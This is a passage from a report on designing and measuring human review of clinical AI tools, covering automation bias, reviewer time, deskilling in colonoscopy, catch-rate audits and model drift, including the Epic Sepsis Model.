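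**Accepting and rejecting an output should be equally easy.** If accepting takes 2 seconds and rejecting takes 45, because the software requires a reason and messages a supervisor, a reviewer with mild doubts and a full list will usually accept. None of the experiments above varied the effort of rejecting, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the remedy takes little work.

The hospital can ask reviewers for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, or it can ask for none in either case. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which recommends that clinicians be able to justify either decision on grounds other than the system having produced the recommendation, and that they record the justification. A one-line reason for either decision seems reasonable for a cancer diagnosis. If reviewers had to give reasons for hundreds of minor outputs a day, they would soon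 be choosing the first one on the menu, so the hospital would do better to ask for none and discuss a few cases afterwards. Whether or not the hospital asks for reasons, the software shouldn't preselect "accept".

An AI that reads scans can abstain when its confidence is low and leave those scans to a person. In a hypothetical example, an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. If it abstains on the 100 scans with the lowest confidence scores, a person reads those without its help. If those 100 contain 25 of the errors, only 15 remain among the other 900. But if the scores predict errors no better than chance, the 100 scans contain about 4 errors, and having a person read them achieves very little. A hospital can check how well the scores predict errors by testing the tool on old scans with known results.

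If CORA had abstained whenever its search process rated the evidence insufficient, it would have answered only 2,207 of 4,855 dermatology questions, fewer than half. The questions in the physicians' experiment came from those 2,207, and CORA's answer was still wrong in one decision out of eight. Abstaining removes some errors but leaves the confident ones, which are probably the hardest for a reviewer to catch. Reviewers may also take an empty space for an all-clear, so the screen should show "not assessed" when the system abstains.

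**Giving reviewers a way to halt the tool.** Software faults repeat, so discarding one bad output may not be enough. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a control that interrupts them, but this is useful only if the reviewer knows where it is, has permission to use it and can carry on working afterwards, since nobody will turn off the tool if the ward can't function without it.

A single reviewer often can't tell that a tool is failing. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before an independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time. A halt button should come with a quick way to report a suspected fault, and someone on each shift should look for patterns across the reports and have the authority to switch the tool off for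 everyone. Some pauses will be unnecessary, which matters more for a tool that finds strokes than for one that drafts letters.

### One scan in a weak and a strong workflow

A hypothetical 64-year-old man has a chest X-ray because of a cough. The AI marks an old scar at the base of his right lung as pneumonia. He also has a small tumour at the top of his left lung. He was standing at a slight angle, so his collarbone partly covers the tumour, and the AI can't assess that area.

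In the weak workflow, the image opens with a box around the scar, the words "pneumonia, 94%" and a finished draft report. The radiologist looks at the box first and sees a shadow that fits the cough. Last year's X-ray is in another program and takes a minute to load, so the radiologist doesn't open it. The radiologist only glances at the top of the left lung, which has no mark on it. Signing the report takes one click, while rejecting it would mean writing a new one. The patient takes antibiotics he doesn't need, the tumour keeps growing, and the hospital records that a radiologist reviewed the AI's output.

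In the strong workflow, the same image opens without any marks and with last year's X-ray beside it. The radiologist searches both lungs and records an unchanged scar on the right and a possible nodule on the left. The AI's result appears only after that, with "pneumonia" for the right lung and "top of left lung not assessed". The software lists the disagreement about the right lung and offers "accept" and "reject" side by side, each with space for a few words. The radiologist compares the two X-rays, rejects the pneumonia finding and types "same scar last year". The nodule stays in the report because only the radiologist can delete a recorded finding, and the patient gets a CT scan.

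The AI has now mistaken three old scars for pneumonia, including this one, since a software update that morning. The radiologist reports the error, and the shift supervisor, who has two similar reports, turns the tool off. The department keeps reading X-rays without it.

The strong workflow could still fail. The radiologist might overlook the nodule on the first search, or see "94%" and decide that the scar has become infected. The workflow is also slower. If each X-ray takes 90 seconds instead of 30, a list of 80 takes an extra 80 minutes. If the hospital doesn't allow for that time, radiologists will probably start typing "normal" into the first box just to see what the AI found.

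## Giving reviewers time, training and practice

A radiologist who enters "normal" just to see the AI's finding is usually short of time, and a better interface can't fix that. Careful review of each output takes time, and a hospital has to set aside that time before it can say how much the AI saves.

### Budgeting the minutes

Suppose a clinic uses AI to draft 120 replies to patients' messages a day, and writing them from scratch would take three minutes each, or six hours in total. Reviewing the drafts for 30 seconds each takes one hour and saves five. Reviewing them for two minutes each takes four hours and saves two. If half the drafts also need a minute of editing, the longer review saves only one hour a day.

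Thirty seconds is too short to review most drafts. At 240 words a minute, a clinician needs about 38 seconds to read a 150-word draft and another 20 to read an 80-word message from the patient. That is nearly a minute before the clinician opens the record to check whether the patient still takes the drug the draft mentions. The five-hour saving therefore depends on reviews too short to catch errors that clinicians can find only by checking the record. A hospital can get a more accurate estimate by timing a few clinicians as they check every fact in a batch of drafts.

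Researchers have measured much smaller savings. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes. It also says the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, when models were weaker than today's. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

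If both sets of figures applied to the invented clinic, only 24 of the 120 messages would need a reply. Saving 20 seconds on each reply would free eight minutes, but reviewers would spend those eight minutes glancing at the other 96 drafts for five seconds each.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt less burdened, which has some value, but the measured time savings were too inconsistent for a hospital to base staffing on.

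Better drafts might improve these numbers. Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 portal messages to compare drafts from six commercial models with what physicians would write. According to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The team then trained the models on a blend of physicians' and AI replies, which brought the drafts closer to physicians' standards. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes an estimate that this could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. This forecast probably applies more to editing than to checking, because a shorter draft takes less time to read but the clinician still has to look up the same kidney result.

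### Errors that reached the send button

Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reported in 2024 that 7% of GPT-4's draft replies would have been unsafe if sent unedited. Newer models may do better. At that rate, the invented clinic would get about eight unsafe drafts a day, so patient safety would depend heavily on the reviewers.

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

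PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and only five of the 20 noticed the problem with the child's reply.

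At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but no more than nine sent that draft unchanged. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and left the error in, perhaps softening the tone or cutting a paragraph. A hospital that treats edited drafts as checked would have counted those as successful reviews.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The study can't show how much harm the drafts did, because all 20 physicians worked with them and some might have missed the child's condition while writing their own reply. It was also a simulation, without a real patient's record or a real patient to worry about.

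### Reviewing scribe notes

Notes from an ambient scribe take longer to review than messages. The 2026 review *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Some clinicians would have spent longer typing the notes themselves, so the scribe may still save time. A hospital that plans to fill the saved time with extra appointments should first subtract the 90 minutes of editing from the typing time saved.

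Reviewing notes can be worth the time. *For the record* cites a set of notes produced by speech-recognition software in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of the errors were presumably misheard words, which often look odd on the page. A scribe that summarises can also leave things out, and omissions are harder to notice. The reduction is good evidence that review helps, but it probably overstates how well review would catch a scribe's omissions.

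*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, found a mean verification rate of 70%. Nearly a third of AI-drafted content went into drafts without line-by-line review, although most users had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The paper suggests that experienced users may check the risky passages and skim the rest. That would be sensible where some parts of a note, such as the drug list, matter more than others. It works less well for omissions, because a reader can't know in advance which passage is missing something. The survey couldn't distinguish selective checking from complacency, and it didn't establish that any unchecked text entered a record unchanged.

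### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention during a long search for something that rarely appears. If one draft in 20 is wrong, a clinician who spends two minutes on each will find an error about every 40 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same clinician will work for about 33 hours between errors and learn in that time that checking changes nothing.

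Missed errors don't correct this impression, because when a clinician skims a faulty draft and sends it, the screen looks the same as it does after a good one, and the patient may never write back. In the survey of documentation, people who had met errors before reported more complete checking, and people who trusted the tool more reported less complete checking. These findings are consistent with this account, but they are associations in one survey. Biro and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their study didn't test it because they didn't vary how often the drafts were wrong.

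Patients can be better off with a more accurate model even if reviewers become less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 50 drafts in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, leaving 20. A better model gets 10 wrong, and its bored reviewers catch only 20%, leaving eight. But with the better model, the clinic with 120 drafts a day spends four hours a day removing roughly one error every four days, and some of those hours might do more good elsewhere. If the errors are mild, that is a reason to consider reviewing only a sample of drafts. If one of them could be a missed clot, the clinic needs a way to direct reviewers' attention to the messages where a clot is possible.

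### What training achieved

Hospitals often respond to automation bias with a training course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary resources and recommendations from GPT-4o.

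The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the model's recommendations unaltered and 22 to see versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored it for its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
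|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

The averages seem to cover all six cases. If so, and if the errors didn't lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the three with wrong advice. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. But the advice contained an error in half the cases, which is far more than a hospital should accept from a tool.

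The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. A hospital has reason to keep its training course, but not to count it as a safeguard.

A later trial suggests that specific help at the moment of decision may do more than general knowledge. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, randomised 72 physicians trained in AI to view ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues. One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.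 Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

This is promising, but the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion as well as a warning, because three other models had in effect marked the answer. Researchers' deliberate errors may also be easier for another model to recognise than mistakes that several models share, which could get a green light. A hospital that tries this should first check how often the light turns red for real errors made by its own tool.

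### Colonoscopy without the AI

Reviewers also need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, and regular work with AI might weaken that skill. Most of the direct evidence on this loss, known as deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, where computer-aided detection marks suspected growths on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

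In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after statistical adjustment.

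A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who continued without AI over the same months, so a seasonal change or some other trend could have lowered the rate. The patients may also have differed. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients, both before and after the software arrives. If high-risk patients fell from 42% to 12% of the unaided examinations because doctors preferred to use the AI for them, the overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill. Such a large shift would probably have shown up in the adjustment, but a smaller one in something nobody recorded might not have.

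A trial that randomised when each centre introduced the software would give a firmer answer. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a reasonable warning that doctors may lose skill, but a poor estimate of how much.

### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without the AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

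| Endoscopists | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of using such software.

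The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the AI is gone. That could happen if deskilling is a habit. They mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, and someone who spends the morning waiting for the software's marks might search less actively in the afternoon. The Polish situation is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to keep its AI.

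The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a loss of skill. The estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish drop. The trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a decline might appear first. It too had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

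If the Polish drop is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Two randomised trials that Sánchez describes found that the software raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 points. If detection rises by 9 points with the AI and falls by 6 without it, a department would still find adenomas in more patients overall unless it did more than 60% of its colonoscopies unaided. Experienced doctors like the Norwegian ones would have no measurable gain from the AI to offset any loss of skill.

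### Skills that trainees never acquire

Deskilling means losing an ability one had. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the ability. That problem is harder to detect because the trainee, unlike an experienced doctor, has no past unaided results to serve as a baseline. An experienced doctor might also regain a lost skill with some practice, whereas a trainee who never learned it has to be taught from the beginning.

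Neither colonoscopy study settles this, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctor had already done at least 100 procedures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors who trained with and without the software, and reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies for those who trained with it. The study was retrospective and covered six endoscopists, so one talented trainee could have changed the result. But the direction of the result makes sense, because the software points out polyps the trainee was about to miss, roughly as a good supervisor would.

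Trainees may learn less when a language model supplies the diagnosis, because they can skip the reasoning. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied medical students who had not yet begun their clinical placements. The students gained most from AI where their own accuracy was weakest, but they didn't seem able to tell when it was helping and when it was harming them. This is a concern for hospitals that rely on junior staff to review AI output, because the people who benefit most from the advice may be the least able to check it.

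### What each remedy costs

Hospitals have five main options, and all of them use up some of what the AI was supposed to save.

| Option | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected review time | Checks too short to find errors | Three more hours a day for 120 drafts, at two minutes instead of 30 seconds |
| Cap on volume | Long lists and tired reviewers | Work above the cap waits or needs other staff |
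| Periodic unaided work | Possible loss of skill | Fewer findings for some patients, where the AI helps |
| AI-free stages in training | Skills that trainees never acquire | Lower detection by trainees, or more supervision |
| Second reviewer | Errors the first reviewer misses | Up to twice the review time |

Protected time should come first, because training can't help a clinician who has only 30 seconds to review a draft. The rota has to set aside this time with no patients booked, since interruptions and heavy caseloads also reduce vigilance. Before paying for four hours of review a day, the invented clinic should ask whether it needs all 120 drafts. If 80% of its messages get no reply, as in New York, and it could turn off drafting for those, reviewing the other 24 at two minutes each would take 48 minutes. The software won't sort the messages perfectly, but even a rough sort would save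 more time than rushing the reviews.

The same arithmetic sets a cap on how many drafts a clinician is given to review. A clinician with one protected hour can review 30 drafts at two minutes each, so the cap is 30. The hospital must decide beforehand what happens to any further drafts, because the cap has no effect if someone approves them quickly at the end of the shift.

When doctors work without the AI to stay in practice, some patients lose its benefit. If the software raises adenoma detection by 9 to 14 percentage points, a department that does 100 colonoscopies a year without it will miss adenomas in roughly 9 to 14 more people. That is hard to justify on the present evidence of deskilling. Patients of experienced doctors who gain little from the software may lose almost nothing. Departments that read scans can avoid the problem by practising on old images with known results, which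 takes staff time but puts no patient at risk.

Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance but says nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a change they could detect. Over 100 unaided colonoscopies, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% can easily score anywhere from 19% to 37% by chance, so an audit of one doctor couldn't distinguish a 6-point decline from chance. A department has to pool its doctors' results, as the Polish researchers did.

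The case for AI-free stages in training conflicts with the Norwegian findings. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees and early-career doctors first, because those doctors find more polyps with it. Withholding it would mean fewer polyps found in today's patients, to protect a skill that may not be at risk. One compromise, which requires a supervisor in the room, is for the supervisor to see the AI's marks while the trainee searches without them. The trainee then gets practice and the patient still benefits from the software. For written diagnosis, asking trainees to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's takes only a few minutes per case.

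A second reviewer helps less than people might expect when an error is hard to see. Only a quarter of the physicians in the message simulation caught the draft about the child with ketoacidosis. If two such physicians reviewed it independently, at least one would catch it about 44% of the time, and less often if each assumed the other was checking carefully. Giving all 120 drafts a second review would take another four hours a day. If 12 of the messages describe a new or worsening symptom, a second review of those alone would take 24 minutes. A nurse could do it by reading the patient's message before the draft.

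## Measuring whether the review works

A nurse's second look at 12 messages a day is worth the 24 minutes it takes only if the nurse catches errors that the first reviewer missed. A hospital has to measure whether that happens. The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest number to get because software can log it automatically. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, is harder to get because someone has to find out which outputs were wrong.

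### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 30 |
| Errors let through | 20 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |

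Reviewers A and B would have the same override rate in a monthly report. But if each needless override replaces a correct output with a wrong one, reviewer A leaves 30 errors and reviewer B leaves 70, which is 20 more than the AI made on its own.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a low override rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is looking closely. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors. In a study they cite, AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human abstractors. Before a hospital counts an override as a caught error, someone other than the reviewer needs to decide whether the reviewer was right.

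The override rate does set a ceiling, because reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of outputs they overrode:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

If a silent trial found that 5% of outputs were wrong and reviewers now override 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. The hospital can work this out without an audit. When the override rate is higher than the error rate, this calculation can't show that reviewers are missing errors.

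Catch rates from real care are rare, but the Kenyan record review provides one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the review's finding that 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final record. Clinicians kept out the other 48, a catch rate of 42%, with a plausible range from 33% to 51%. In the simulation with AI-drafted messages, physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts. Both results involve older models, and another hospital cannot infer its own reviewers' catch rate from either.

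### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure the catch rate most directly by giving reviewers drafts whose errors it already knows. In a test copy of the record system, it mixes faulty drafts with sound ones, has reviewers work through them as usual, and counts how many faulty ones they stop.

At a realistic error rate of 5%, reviewers have to read 1,000 outputs to see 50 errors, which takes 33 hours at two minutes each. Raising the error rate to 25% cuts that to under seven hours, but reviewers who find an error in every fourth output will soon search harder than they do on a normal shift. They probably also search harder when they know they are being tested, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

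The choice of errors can bias the result in either direction. A wrong dose is easy to write into a draft and fairly easy to spot, so a test full of wrong doses is a poor measure of whether reviewers notice a missing allergy. The AI's own mistakes are better test cases, and the hospital can collect them from its silent trial and from incident reports. The hospital should also report dangerous errors separately, since a reviewer could score 60% by catching every spelling mistake but none of the clots the AI missed.

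Planting errors in live work would show more accurately how carefully reviewers normally check outputs, but some errors would get past them and reach patients. The method is therefore unacceptable unless a second barrier reliably stops every planted error, which few hospitals could guarantee. Staff should know that tests take place, even if they don't know which outputs are faulty. The results should be used to fix the workflow rather than to punish reviewers, because reviewers who expect punishment will override anything doubtful during the test.

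### Reviewing a random sample again

A hospital can also have a second person recheck a random sample of real outputs, including those the first reviewer accepted, since a reviewer can't flag a failure they don't recognise. The second person shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same blinding for people who audit AI judges (models that grade another system's output). It also recommends a random review of cases that nobody flagged, since an AI judge can't refer a failure it doesn't recognise either.

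Reviewer A accepted 960 outputs, 20 of them wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about four of those errors and take nearly seven hours to recheck. Finding four would be consistent with about 5 to 48 errors among the 960, and so with a catch rate between 38% and 85%. The sample would show that errors are getting through, but that range is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

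The second reviewer will also miss errors, which makes the first one look better. Suppose the second reviewer rechecks all 960 outputs and finds only 10 of the 20 errors the first one missed. The hospital then counts 40 AI errors instead of 50 and calculates a catch rate of 75% instead of 60%. The bias is largest when both reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, as doctors often do.

Experts may not agree on what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A third person can settle factual disputes, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. For disputes about judgment, the hospital should report a range.

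Using an AI judge as the second reviewer would allow much larger samples, but evidence suggests that AI judges often miss some of the most important errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs that detected added or altered content well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a paediatric system, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

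A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that misses all five and raises five false alarms still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes. The judge's results also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital can reasonably use a judge to pick out extra notes for people to check, as long as people also read a random sample.

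Second review raises fewer ethical problems than planting errors, but it uses real patients' notes. An auditor who finds a wrong drug in a note has to tell the treating clinician at once, so the audit should follow within days of the original review.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show who was right, so a hospital does not have to rely entirely on another reviewer's opinion. It can check whether patients who received an approved message went to the emergency department within a week, or whether a woman with a clear mammogram developed cancer before her next screening.

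Measuring the review works only where the correct answer eventually becomes known, and that often depends on the reviewer's decision. When the endocrinologist accepts the thyroid tool's flag, a biopsy shows whether the nodule was cancer. When the endocrinologist overrides it, there is usually no biopsy, and a slow-growing cancer may stay hidden for years. The hospital would have good data on the flags its doctors accepted and very little on the ones they rejected. It can't leave suspicious nodules alone to see what happens, or order biopsies that patients don't need.

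Patient outcomes have many causes. A patient may recover despite a bad recommendation or deteriorate after a good one, so a hospital needs far more cases to judge the review by outcomes than by checking the AI's outputs directly. Staff also have to link records from several places, and the hospital can count harm only after patients have suffered it.

According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the EU AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A missed breast cancer may take two years to discover, and a hospital that kept the logs for only six months couldn't then reconstruct what the radiologist saw.

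Few hospitals can rely on outcome results from elsewhere. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### How many errors a test needs

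The 60% catch rate of reviewer A comes from 50 errors, and another 50 would give a somewhat different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the measured catch rate and n is the number of errors. For 30 caught out of 50, this gives 60% plus or minus about 14 points, or roughly 46% to 74%. For reviewer B, it gives 9% to 31%. Fifty errors are therefore enough to show that A is better than B, but not to show that A is better than someone who scores 50%.

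Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 370 errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, someone has to check 7,400 outputs to find that many, and if a better model gets only 1% wrong, the number rises to 37,000. Reviewers are therefore harder to measure on live work when the AI is more accurate. Hospitals can pool their reviewers' results, and for rare, dangerous errors they will probably have to rely on errors planted on purpose.

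A catch rate can also go out of date. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use a tool repeatedly. They split the overall effect of a tool at a given time into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

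The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the tool's help. The habituation effect is the difference between a person who has had the tool all along and one who is using it for the first time. In an invented example, a new tool leads to 8 more correct decisions per 100, but this gain falls to 2 as clinicians come to trust the tool more over six months. A two-week pilot would show a benefit of 8, although the lasting benefit is 2. The benefit could also grow over time if clinicians learn where the tool is weak.

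Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by randomising clinicians to start and stop using a tool at different times, alongside some who always have it and some who never do. The clinicians who stop would show whether the tool had weakened or improved their unaided work. The method assumes that the software doesn't change and gives a single recommendation, which excludes many language models. An ordinary hospital could still stagger when clinicians start using a tool, and it should at least repeat its planted-error test after a few months, with new errors.

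### Checking the model itself

A reviewer who consistently catches 60% of the AI's errors misses 20 when the AI makes 50, and 60 when it makes 150. The hospital also has to track the AI's error rate, because individual clinicians can't detect a gradual change in a model's data. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes this point about endoscopists.

Measurement starts with local validation before launch. For a tool that predicts risk, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring discrimination (whether patients who later fall ill get higher scores than those who don't) and calibration (whether about 20 in 100 patients with a 20% score do fall ill). They also recommend estimating how many alerts staff will receive. A tool with good discrimination and bad calibration ranks patients properly but has its alert threshold in the wrong place.

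An AI system's performance can drift after launch even if nobody changes the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and the data that other systems supply. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a kidney test in different units, a model may wrongly flag every patient as having kidney failure.

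Successful treatment can look like drift. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff treat them early and prevent 20 of those deteriorations. In the records, only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the alert seems half as accurate as in the silent trial. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would learn to rate patients like the 20 who were rescued as low-risk. To separate the effect of treatment from real drift, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where feasible, or comparisons between wards that start using the tool at different times.

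A fixed set of old cases with known answers can help narrow down the cause. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest rescoring such a set to check whether an AI judge has changed, and a hospital can do the same with a clinical tool. If the tool's results on the old cases change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while live results get worse, the hospital should look at its patients, its data and how staff use the tool.

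The hospital should also run the fixed set whenever the developer sends an update. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each institution keep its own record of the version in use and reassess the tool after a new version, a new device, a shift in patients or a redesigned workflow. Each reassessment can be scaled to the change. A new scanner might require a few hundred test images, while a reworded menu needs much less testing.

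The hospital should also split the error rate by patient group. In an invented example, an ambient scribe makes errors in 5% of notes overall, but the rate is 4% for patients who speak the hospital's main language (36 of 900 notes) and 14% for those who use an interpreter (14 of 100). With only 100 notes, the rate for interpreter users could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, so the hospital should sample more of their notes instead of waiting for them to accumulate. It should also split the catch rate by group, since reviewers may miss more errors in interpreter users' notes.

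Splitting results by group isn't enough if the hospital measures the wrong thing. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses a risk algorithm that was based on healthcare costs and disadvantaged Black patients. Comparing its scores with how ill the patients were would have been a better test than checking how well it predicted costs, which could easily have missed the problem.

### The Epic sepsis model

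Agyei also examines the Epic Sepsis Model. Cognizant notes that FDA hadn't cleared the model, so only the hospitals themselves were overseeing it. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the independent evaluation in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays and compared its alerts with the patients who developed sepsis:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
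| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

These counts give the model's 67% miss rate and 88% false-alert rate. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, 660 got timely antibiotics from their clinicians anyway, which leaves 183 whom an alert might have helped.

If reviewers rejected all 6,128 false alerts and acted on all 843 true ones, their catch rate for false alerts would be 100%, but the model would still have given no warning about 1,709 patients with sepsis.

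These figures predate Epic's 2022 overhaul of the model. In October of that year, STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Evaluation methods have also become stricter. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, excluded the scores that the model had produced after clinicians already suspected sepsis, and found that its accuracy fell to roughly that of a coin toss. A hospital that runs the revised version should test it the same way.

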